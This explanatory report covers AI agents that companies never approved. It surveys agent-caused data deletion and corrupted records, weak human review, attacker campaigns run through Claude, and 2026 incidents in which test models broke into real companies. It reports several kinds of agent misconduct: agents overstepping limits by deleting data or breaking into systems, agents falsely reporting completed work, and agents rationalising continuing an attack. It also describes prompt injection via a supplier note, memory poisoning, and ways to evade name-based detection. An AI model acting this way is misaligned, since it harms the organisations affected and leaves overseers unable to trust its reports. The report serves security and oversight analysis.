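The security firm Cyera has tried to count such accidents. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. The records came from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved no outside attacker.

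| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Poor access control, bypassed safeguards or excess privileges | 59 |
| Exposed data and secrets | 22 |
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Disrupted services, including physical ones | 30 |
| Damage to records that nobody notices at first | 23 |
| Financial harm | 19 |

These categories add up to 218, not 188. Some cases may belong to more than one category, or the categories may include cases that involved an attacker, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference.

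The collection is also broader than the headline suggests. The disrupted services include robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers. The collection also includes a Sears chatbot that exposed 3.7 million customer records, but the cause seems to have been a badly configured database rather than the chatbot's actions. Three separate cases each involve a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop. These may be three companies with the same bill or one incident recorded three times.

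Public records of this kind tend to preserve the first version of a story. Cyera's article, published on 28 May, still reports that PocketOS permanently lost recent data, though Crane and Railway had both announced its recovery a month earlier. It also describes the AWS outage without including Amazon's reply. The AI-written summary in the OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), also mentions significant data loss. Someone compiling a similar collection from mid-October news would probably have counted the Swedish television series.

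The total depends heavily on the definition. A second Cyera article, *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Eisner, 2026), classified 219 of 500 randomly sampled cases (44%) as harm done by an agent that was trying to help, whereas the 188 cases are less than 3% of the 7,246 records. Eisner's examples include a laboratory evaluation that, he acknowledges, involved no production breach.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to the spread of coding agents and OpenClaw, which is probably part of the explanation, but such accidents had also become news, so people were more likely to report them. They also expect that many leaks and permission failures never become public. Cyera sells data security products and would benefit if companies worried more about agents. Its collection is good evidence that these accidents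 happen and that deletion is a common kind. It can't be used to calculate how often they happen, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident, and it doesn't separate approved agents from unapproved ones.

### Did over half of UK firms have a rogue agent?

*Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) takes its headline from a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, commissioned the survey. According to *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (The News International, 2026), 53% of the British respondents said they had seen an agent break company policy in ways that affected the business or its customers. The figure for all eight countries was 31%.

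"Gone rogue" here means breaking company policy, which covers much more than an agent out of control. It includes an agent that sends a customer an unauthorised discount or saves a file in the wrong country. The finding does not separate these cases from a deleted database or show whether the agents were approved. It also doesn't measure frequency, since a company with one incident in three years counts the same as a company with one every week.

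The British figure also comes from few people. If the eight countries had equal shares of the sample, about 86 respondents were British and about 45 of them said yes. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of around ten percentage points either way. The gap between Britain and the average is large enough that it may be real, but British managers could be more willing to admit a problem, or could work under stricter policies. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a higher figure from a more loosely worded survey by the research firm EMA, in which 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope. Those actions need not have harmed anyone.

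### What carries over to unapproved agents

The conditions behind the PocketOS and AWS accidents also exist on the accounts analyst's laptop. Her agent has broad access to the shared drive, can take irreversible actions such as sending an email, and never asks her before running a command. If she asked it to "tidy up last year's invoices", it could delete a folder that the auditors need.

Her account has fewer permissions than a software engineer's, though. It can't delete the finance system's database, and the company presumably backs up its shared drive somewhere her login can't reach. An unapproved agent in an accounts department may therefore do less damage than an approved one in an engineering team. An engineer who runs an unapproved agent on a machine full of production tokens poses a greater risk.

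Companies would probably take longer to discover damage by unapproved agents, but none of these sources measured this. Crane knew which agent had acted and contacted Railway's managers within ten minutes. A security team that finds that a folder was deleted under the analyst's name would first suspect her or an intruder using her account. She might not realise that her agent was responsible, and if she did, she would have a reason to keep quiet. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 83% of users whose awareness was known noticed the harm immediately. Those users were working alongside a coding agent, whereas the analyst's agent runs at seven in the morning whether or not she is there.

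Recovery would probably be worse too. Whoever restores the data needs to know when the damage began and what else the agent changed, and the transcripts that could show this are on her laptop or, for other employees, on a rented server. The company would also have nobody to ask for help, whereas PocketOS was a paying customer of Railway, which therefore had a commercial reason to search for its data.

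How often unapproved agents cause such damage is unknown. The four cases, Cyera's collection and the surveys contain no figure for it.

### People delete databases too

Amazon fairly argues that a manual action could have caused the same outage, and the Swedish series appears to be an example of a person doing that. Railway built its 48-hour delay for customers who deleted things by accident, long before PocketOS's agent called the API. Deletions by people rarely make international news, so the reports give a distorted picture of how agents compare with staff.

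Abdelwahab replies that agents differ from people because they act faster, work from an interpretation of the task that can drift, and often lack an accurate idea of which systems are live. He adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on. The reports collected by Zhong and colleagues give this some support. Where the agent's reaction was known, it continued as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, acknowledged the harm in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. But the agent that deleted the 48,000 files did stop and tell the developer. Nobody has compiled equivalent figures for people, who also sometimes hide their mistakes.

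A fair comparison of agents and staff would need the number of tasks each group performed as well as the number of accidents. Suppose a company records six accidental deletions in a year, four by agents and two by staff. If agents made 8,000 of its 10,000 changes, they caused one deletion per 2,000 changes and the staff caused one per 1,000. The agents would be safer, although they caused most of the accidents. The result would reverse if each group had made half the changes.

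The tasks would also have to be similar. Companies may give agents routine work and keep dangerous changes for experienced engineers, which would make agents look safer than they are. Ideally, a company would randomly assign comparable tasks to agents and staff, with the same permissions and backups, and record how much each accident destroyed, how long it took to notice and how much was recoverable. It would also need to count near misses, since a good backup can reduce a major loss to an hour's disruption without making the person or agent any more careful.

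Few companies could assemble such data from their existing logs, because when an agent uses an employee's login, its mistakes would be counted as the employee's. If the analyst's agent deleted a folder, the deletion would raise the recorded error rate for accounts staff.

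## How can an unapproved agent distort records and decisions?

A wrong figure in a spreadsheet is harder to notice than a deleted folder, which someone will eventually find missing. People carry on using the figure, and it can lead to a bad decision long before anyone questions it.

This kind of hard-to-notice damage may become more typical as models improve. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested how well 19 models preserved documents over a long series of edits. The damage from weaker models was mostly lost content, while the damage from the strongest was mostly content that remained but was wrong.

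An agent can cause a bad decision by writing a wrong figure into a record or by following a misleading note in its own memory. It can also rank or approve things in place of the person who should judge them, or pass an error to another agent that treats it as fact.

### An invoice matched to the wrong supplier

Suppose the €3,180 invoice comes from Harbour Packaging, and the finance system also lists an unrelated company called Harbour Packing Supplies. The accounts department tracks invoices in a shared spreadsheet, which the manager uses when releasing payments. On Friday the analyst's agent searches for "Harbour", gets both records and picks the wrong one.

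| Step | What happens | What a reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the invoice | The agent extracts the name, amount and order number correctly | An ordinary invoice in the mailbox |
| Finding the supplier | The agent chooses Harbour Packing Supplies | At most, a routine search under the analyst's name |
| Updating the spreadsheet | The agent adds a row with the wrong supplier, the right amount and the word "matched" | A complete row, last edited by the analyst |
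| Drafting the payment | The agent drafts €3,180 to the wrong company's account | A valid draft to a supplier the company already uses |
| Approving the payment | The manager compares the draft with the spreadsheet and releases it | Two records that agree |
| Reporting | The agent tells the analyst that it has processed all eleven invoices | A short, cheerful message on Telegram |

The manager checked the draft against the row, but the agent had written both, so they were bound to agree. To catch the error, someone would have had to compare the invoice with the supplier's record, because the names and bank details on the two differ. A control that flags payments to new accounts wouldn't help, because Harbour Packing Supplies is a genuine supplier.

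The mistake probably goes unnoticed until Harbour Packaging sends a reminder some weeks later. Until then, the list of overdue payments omits a company that is still owed money, and the spending report credits the wrong supplier. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and agents, describes the same pattern, in which an agent can work through several steps without exposing a failure to its user and carry the error into whatever it does next.

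### How often agents get records wrong

Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research measured such errors without an answer key by giving a model an editing task and then asking it to reverse the edit. In one task, the model had to split a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, the three strongest models had degraded an average of 25% of the content. The average for all 19 models was 50%.

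About 80% of the damage came from occasional bad rounds that lowered the score by at least ten points out of 100, while other rounds returned the document almost intact. An analyst who checked her agent's first few runs could easily find nothing wrong and stop checking.

The 25% is not an error rate for an invoice agent. The analyst's agent mostly adds rows, and models handle local changes like these better than splitting and merging whole documents. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and says that production systems can reduce such errors by verifying their work. Developers have also released stronger models since. Before that, the share of content that OpenAI's models preserved had already risen from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months.

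Later tests still found that agents do worse on longer jobs. *DocOps* (2026) found this on a set of 210 document-editing tasks, and *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found it when testing nine models on tasks that included keeping a ledger. In 28 of the second study's 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric curve fitted the decline best, as would happen if every step had the same chance of going wrong. If each step of the analyst's forty-step run were 99.5% reliable, the run would have about an 82% chance (0.995⁴⁰) of finishing without errors. Both studies tested only models, so they can't show whether a tired clerk would do better.

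An agent's report of its own work isn't enough to catch its errors, because the report may be false. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents that had departed from what their users expected. The model found 6,623 such failures, and in 679 of them the agent had reported doing something it hadn't done. One user discovered that an agent had updated only 14 of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise. Reddit users post about what annoys them, so these figures show what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are.

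### Would the manager notice?

Experiments on people who review agents' work suggest that many errors would get past the manager. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests were unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable.

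| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

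More information helped the volunteers, but they took longer and refused a few more harmless requests. The gap between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with all the evidence on screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The study was small and exploratory, and its volunteers knew that they were there to judge requests. A manager who reads one bad draft among several hundred good ones has less reason to be suspicious and has no log of the agent's steps.

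Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a large technology firm work with an agent that used a web browser. When the task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, the person and the agent together got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, though the basket contained only two. The researchers later built a display that helped a different group of twelve find errors faster. It made no meaningful difference to their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. They often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

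Effort also affects whether people correct an AI system's mistakes. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. For the manager, opening eleven attachments is extra work, while the spreadsheet is already on his screen.

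People may also check less as they get used to an agent. *Waypoint* (2026) cites research which found that programmers gave more approvals and fewer review comments with repeated exposure to code changes written by agents. The agents may have improved over the same period, which would make some of that trust reasonable. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects evidence that people rely on poor shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. The manager could likewise trust the agent's row in the spreadsheet because it looks neat.

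### A misleading note in memory

After Friday's run, the agent may save a note that invoices from "Harbour" belong to Harbour Packing Supplies. Next month it may skip the search because of that note and repeat the mistake. An attacker who can alter the memory file could deliberately add a false note, for example that a supplier has changed its bank details or that the manager no longer needs to be asked about payments above €5,000.

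*The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tested models by giving them the underlying evidence together with an outdated note that stated a wrong conclusion. Every model tended to follow the note, and accuracy fell by 33 to 78 percentage points. The stronger models ignored the old note when they also had a correct, up-to-date one. The analyst's agent would have only the one note about Harbour, because nobody has told it that the note is wrong. The tests included small models that can run on a laptop, so a leading commercial model might be less likely to follow a wrong note.

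Anyone reviewing the second payment would have trouble finding the cause. The invoice is genuine, and the agent followed its saved information consistently. The error is in a line written a month earlier, in a file on the analyst's laptop that the reviewer doesn't know about.

### Ranking and approving in someone else's place

The company has one employee draft each payment and another release it, so that two people look at it. Once the agent drafts the payments, the manager who releases them may be the first person to look. If he also builds an agent to release them, nobody looks, but the finance system still shows that one employee drafted each payment and another released it.

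An agent can also take over a decision without any power to approve it. Suppose the analyst asks her agent to compare three quotes for next year's packaging and recommend one. The manager receives a ranked list with a one-sentence explanation for each supplier, and signs with the top-ranked one. He formally made the decision, but the agent chose which terms to mention and how to weigh price against delivery time. If it left out a penalty clause, he couldn't take that into account.

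A supplier that knows customers use agents has a reason to write its quote to appeal to them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommend descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language. A quote is also written by someone who wants to be chosen, so an agent might respond to its wording in the same way. However, the warning concerns tools and doesn't establish how easily a seller could sway a purchase.

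### When one agent relies on another

If the manager's agent reads the shared spreadsheet, it will find "matched" beside the Harbour invoice. It cannot tell whether a person checked the match or another agent guessed it. The error passes from one agent to the other through the spreadsheet, even if the two have no direct connection.

*The Delegation Danger Band* also tested a live handover, in which one copy of a model wrote notes for another. The first copy saw only some of the transactions and noted which category was largest. It then received the rest and wrote a correction. The larger models completed this sequence in more than 80% of runs, but the smallest in only 5%. When outdated text reached the second copy, some models relied on it just as they had relied on notes written by the researchers.

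The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement scenario in which an attacker can change contracts through an agent with too much access. Other agents have gradually come to rely on that agent's output, so they would presumably treat an altered contract as genuine.

Another scenario in the guidance begins without an attacker. Some agents plan a job, some retrieve information and others carry out the actions. A small flaw makes them repeatedly revise the plan and pass unclear subtasks to one another, until the system runs short of resources. Some steps fail, and agents fill the gaps with invented output that the next agents accept as true. One of them then selects a malicious or badly configured tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system. These compromise another agent, spread more false information and expose sensitive data. The guidance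 attributes the failure to the way the parts are connected rather than to any single bug. It doesn't present either scenario as a real event, and a lone agent on an analyst's laptop couldn't fail in quite this way.

### Bad advice at Meta

In March 2026, an AI agent's wrong answer led to a security incident at Meta. The Information, a technology news site, first reported it, using internal messages and an incident report. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) added Meta's response.

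A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer at the company asked an in-house agent to analyse it, expecting to see the answer privately, but the agent posted its reply on the forum without asking him. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they had no authority to view. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

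Meta told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent had only answered a question. A note in the footer identified the author as a bot, and the employee acknowledged this in a reply on the thread. Meta's spokesperson argued that the engineer who acted on the advice could have avoided the incident by doing other checks. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's internal report also mentioned other, unspecified causes, and a source saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

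The agent was therefore only part of the cause, and a colleague could have given the same bad advice. But the agent didn't need permission to change access settings, because a person with that permission made the change on its advice. So restricting an agent to giving advice doesn't remove this risk. The label on the reply didn't prevent the mistake either, and the analyst's agent adds no such label when it edits the spreadsheet under her name.

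### Tracing the decision

Suppose an auditor investigates the Harbour payment. The spreadsheet's history and the finance system both show the analyst as the author, and the finance system shows the manager as the approver. The auditor would naturally conclude that the analyst misread a list and the manager missed the error. That account of what happened is wrong, regardless of who is legally responsible for the loss.

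The manager's approval doesn't show how carefully he looked. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, points out that when a record contains only "accept" or "reject", a checked item and a rubber-stamped one look the same.

The best evidence is the agent's transcript, which might show that the search returned two suppliers and that the model chose one. The transcript is on the analyst's laptop, but another employee's could be on a home computer that the company has no right to search. If the analyst has deleted OpenClaw, the transcript may be gone.

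The auditor could try to reproduce the error by giving the agent the same instruction again, but this might not work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because models behave partly at random and the surrounding text and data change. The inbox now holds different messages and the memory file has new notes, so even if the agent picks the right supplier this time, it may have picked the wrong one in March.

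Errors are even harder to trace when several agents are involved. In the guidance's scenario on accountability, a group of agents makes an error while approving payments or updating records. Each agent made a small part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so investigators struggle to establish which part caused the error. They at least have a known set of logs to start from if the system was approved, but if it wasn't, they may not realise that several agents were involved, or that any were.

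### Why so few cases are public

Few documented cases of distorted records or decisions involve an unapproved agent. The agent in the Meta case was an in-house tool. The Verge also mentions a Meta employee whose OpenClaw agent deleted emails when she asked it to sort her inbox, but it doesn't say whether the company had approved the agent. The deletions were also visible. The 23 cases from Cyera in which damage to records went unnoticed at first may all involve approved agents.

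The shortage of cases is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because a case becomes public only if someone notices the error, traces it to an agent and tells people outside the company. At Meta, the error exposed data, the reply was labelled as a bot's, and a journalist saw the company's incident report. The AI Incident Database's entry for the case, *Incident 1471*, links to one press article, so there might have been no entry if the journalist had not seen the report.

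Users also often fail to notice or recall an agent's failures. In a survey of 73 experienced users by Mittal and colleagues, the failures that participants rated as most serious were also those they considered hardest to notice. Only 36 could describe a specific failure when first asked. Together they recalled 14 of the 23 types of failure, but after participants read example scenarios, each of the 23 was familiar to at least some of them from their own experience. Most participants were software engineers and researchers, who probably watch their agents more closely than an accounts department would.

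The analyst has her own reason to keep quiet about her agent, and the company can correct the Harbour payment without knowing about it. The company would ask Harbour Packing Supplies for €3,180 back, pay Harbour Packaging and apologise to it, and record the episode as a clerical error.

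## What happens when someone builds an agent in order to break in?

The analyst built her agent to save time on invoices. An employee who wanted to steal from the company could have used the same program, and so could a criminal with no connection to the company. An agent lets either of them work faster, carry on overnight and attempt things they couldn't do by hand, but it doesn't come with access. The employee's agent can use whatever his account can open, while the criminal has to steal a password or token, or find a flaw that lets him in.

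### An employee who wants to steal

Suppose one of the analyst's colleagues is leaving for a competitor and wants to take the company's supplier prices with him. He is already allowed to read the contracts, but there are several thousand of them, and extracting the prices by hand would take weeks. An agent could do it over a weekend without him writing any code, and it could alter records just as quickly. If the company closed his login but forgot to revoke an access token, an agent on a rented server could keep reading the contracts after he left.

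The agent could not open the personnel database, because his account can't. But it might find access he didn't know he had. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so after finding a token in an unrelated file.

An insider can also gain power by misusing an agent that their employer runs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a hypothetical example of an agent that installs security patches on company devices and has permission to write almost anywhere in their file systems. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent, another confused deputy, does both because its permissions allow both. The insider needs no agent of their own, so a company could have this problem even if it had found and removed every unapproved agent.

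### Campaigns run by outsiders

Anthropic has published several accounts of attackers who used its Claude models. In a case from August 2025, covered in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), an extortionist's agent analysed stolen financial data to decide how much ransom to demand, then wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes spies whose agents carried out most of an operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had since begun to work this way.

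| Attacker | Organisations targeted | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected state-sponsored group (November 2025 report) | Government and critical infrastructure bodies in several countries | 80–90% of tactical operations |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Much of the operation, from building tools to sorting stolen data |
| Chinese-speaking group | About 50 | Research and reconnaissance around the clock, with people joining in for break-ins |
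| Suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | One software provider and, through it, about 200 of its customers | "Nearly all of the work" |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Reconnaissance and attempted break-ins, under a person's direction |

Organisations that were targeted were not necessarily harmed. The Russian group's total includes organisations that appeared only in its plans. The criminal who attacked 30 AI companies wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. The ShinyHunters affiliate did take data belonging to about 200 customers.

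The shares of work are Anthropic's own estimates, and readers can easily overestimate the agents' role from them. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. An agent can perform 90% of the operations without making the most important choices, because choosing a ministry to spy on is one decision, while searching its network may take thousands of small steps.

The reports contain better evidence of speed and persistence. In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The Chinese-speaking group's agents saved target lists and instructions between sessions and kept working while their owners were away. The Russian group's agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it.

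Anthropic also concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", but its cases support this less well. The best example is a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media and stole about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Russian group's activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. These cases mostly show that capable people can now do more with less help, and provide less evidence about what beginners can do.

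All these attackers still needed a way in, and most of the ShinyHunters affiliates' break-ins began with compromised credentials. Anthropic says the places where the attackers looked for tokens included agents that victims had set up themselves. It also mentions prompt injection against OpenClaw installations. An honest employee's unapproved agent could therefore give an attacker's agent the access it needs.

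Campaigns like these are not typical of the misuse Anthropic detects. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds used Claude to write malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a victim's network. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample may not represent all banned accounts. As Martin points out, Anthropic's September report contains no overall figures for the scale of misuse.

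### A quarter of breaches by 2028?

Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2028, 25% of enterprise breaches would trace back to abuse of AI agents by outsiders and malicious insiders. It expected disgruntled employees to create agents for harmful purposes. The announcement gives no calculation for the 25% figure, which is best read as an informed guess.

Agent-run attacks have become more prominent since then, as Gartner expected, but that isn't enough to tell whether they will account for a quarter of all breaches. Anthropic's cases are a small part of the agent-run total, and they come without a count of all breaches to compare them with. IBM's 43% figure for shadow AI incidents can't be used to estimate the share, because it includes incidents involving staff who meant no harm.

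The prediction is also worded too loosely to tell whether it covers breaches in which a criminal uses an agent to write malware and then does the rest himself. Including them could make the share far higher than counting only breaches in which an agent did the breaking in. Investigators would also miss some cases, because an agent using a stolen token leaves much the same records as the token's owner.

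### Break-ins during laboratory tests

In 2026 four AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests. Nobody intended the models to attack these organisations, so the incidents are evidence of what an agent can do without a malicious person directing it.

| Developer | The task | How the model got online | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Retrieve hidden text from a practice computer | A configuration error | Broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents |
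| OpenAI | Exploit security flaws in a test environment | It exploited an unknown flaw in OpenAI's own set-up | Broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data |
| Meta | A cybersecurity test | A configuration error | Exploited a flaw in another company's service |
| Google | Retrieve information from a fictional company's software | Testers left access open by mistake | Entered three companies' systems |

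In July 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It added a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The four incidents comprised seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but not which systems they were allowed to attack.

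- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
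- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

In its July account, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task.

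OpenAI's models had instructions to pursue advanced attacks. OpenAI (2026) had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and switched off the filters that normally block it, to measure the most they could do. After getting online, the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test and broke in to get them. They performed tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

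Neither company's staff stopped the attack at the start. In its later technical report, OpenAI dates the compromise to 11–13 July and its discovery of suspicious activity to 19 July. A monitoring tool had flagged agents in a similar test on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. Hugging Face found the intrusion independently, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted detection with the first warning.

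The Meta and Google incidents resembled Anthropic's because the same testing firm, Irregular, was involved in all of them. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as calling the Meta case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. In the Google tests, the fictional company again had a real company's name. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's model, Gemini, guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from public repositories in the other two. Gemini stopped when it determined that the companies were real. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds that Google reported no damage and did not consider the behaviour misaligned. Anthropic's first assessment of its own models was similarly mild, but it revised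 that assessment after a longer investigation.

An employee's home-made agent differs greatly from these systems. The developers ran some models that the public could not use, and Anthropic and OpenAI had removed safeguards that customers can't remove. They also had the budget to run the models for many hours. OpenAI's agents shared credentials and findings through an improvised message board. The analyst has twenty dollars of credit and a model with its safeguards on. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

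But some of the break-ins required little sophistication. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and other basic vulnerabilities, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed. A less capable agent might also get into systems this poorly protected. The Hugging Face intrusion, which relied on previously unknown flaws, is much weaker evidence about what an ordinary agent could do.

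### How much can model providers stop?

A provider can refuse a harmful request, block it with a separate filter or ban the account. Guru and colleagues describe filters on Anthropic's most capable models that block requests for ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive. Security professionals can apply for a verification programme that lets them continue legitimate work that resembles an attacker's.

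The September threat report contains some evidence that these filters work. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, which have the strongest protections, apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but they may have chosen those because they were cheaper, easier to obtain or good enough.

Bans usually come after some harm has been done. After Anthropic detected the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025, it spent ten days investigating and banning accounts as it identified them. A ban also does less against an attacker who uses somebody else's account. The French-speaking hacktivist ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, mixing his requests with their owners' requests. If an attacker stole the analyst's model key, his requests would appear under her name and use up her credit.

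Refusals can also hinder defenders. According to PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*, safeguards on American models blocked Hugging Face from analysing some 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. Hugging Face turned instead to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

A dishonest employee is even harder for a provider to recognise. The colleague who wants the supplier prices can ask his agent to read the contracts and put the prices in a spreadsheet, and an honest purchasing manager might make the same request. To tell them apart, the provider would need to know that the colleague is about to join a competitor, which his employer may not know yet either.

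Downloadable models, also called open-weight models, remove most of these checks. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run one without an account, so no provider can filter their requests or ban them. They can also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. In the August 2026 article that Claims Journal carried, Reuters reported that the US government's planned voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models. Freely available attack frameworks supply much of the other software an attacker needs, although the attacker still needs a way in.

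The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source ones to avoid being watched. The published cases may therefore leave out some of the most careful attackers.

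## How can an organisation find agents it never approved?

The analyst's agent leaves several traces: a program and a folder on her laptop, encrypted traffic to a model provider, a permission in the mail service and a series of drafts in the finance system's log. A different team or supplier holds each record, and none of the records is labelled "agent". Her company could also search code, read expense claims and ask its staff.

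### Microsoft's searches for OpenClaw

Many companies run security software that records which programs start on their laptops, which files change and which connections open. In February 2026 Microsoft published a set of searches, which it calls hunts, that look for OpenClaw in the past 30 days of such records. The main ones cover five signs:

- **Running programs.** The search lists every program whose file name or command contains "openclaw" or one of two earlier names, "moltbot" and "clawdbot", with the device and the account.
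- **Skill installs.** It finds commands that install a skill from ClawHub and lists the skills on the fewest devices first.
- **High-privilege grants.** It lists programs with powerful OAuth permissions, their publishers and the number of users who consented.
- **Listening services.** It finds agent programs that have started to accept connections, which may mean that a control page is exposed.
- **Spawned shells.** It finds agent programs that have opened a command shell or a download tool.

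The last sign is weak by itself, because agents normally run commands. Microsoft advises security teams to look first at cases where the shell accesses stored credentials, installs software or connects to an unusual destination.

Running the first search would find the analyst's agent immediately, provided her laptop sends its records to Microsoft's product. The search wouldn't show whether anyone had approved the agent. Microsoft tells the security team to check whether the device belongs to an approved trial, so the company needs a list of those trials.

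Microsoft has since automated part of this work. In May, it announced a feature that discovers agents on Windows devices, starting with OpenClaw (Microsoft, 2026). The documentation for its security product, Microsoft Defender, now lists more than twenty agents and coding extensions that Defender can discover, but the list doesn't include programs that employees wrote themselves.

### When the name changes

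Four of the five searches depend on names. An employee would disappear from most of the results by renaming the program and its folder, or by using a fork, which is a copy of the code that other programmers develop under a new name. The search words don't match IronClaw, Nanobot, or even Warelay, OpenClaw's original name. A skill that someone copies into the folder by hand also leaves no install command to find.

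Home-made agents have no product name. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, sorted the evidence that agents leave on a Windows computer into six layers: the program's identity, what it is running, its connections, installation records, configuration files and the history of past use. Claude Code left evidence in all six. A short Python script that imitated an agent ran under the program name Python and left evidence in only two layers, a connection to Anthropic's API and a command shell.

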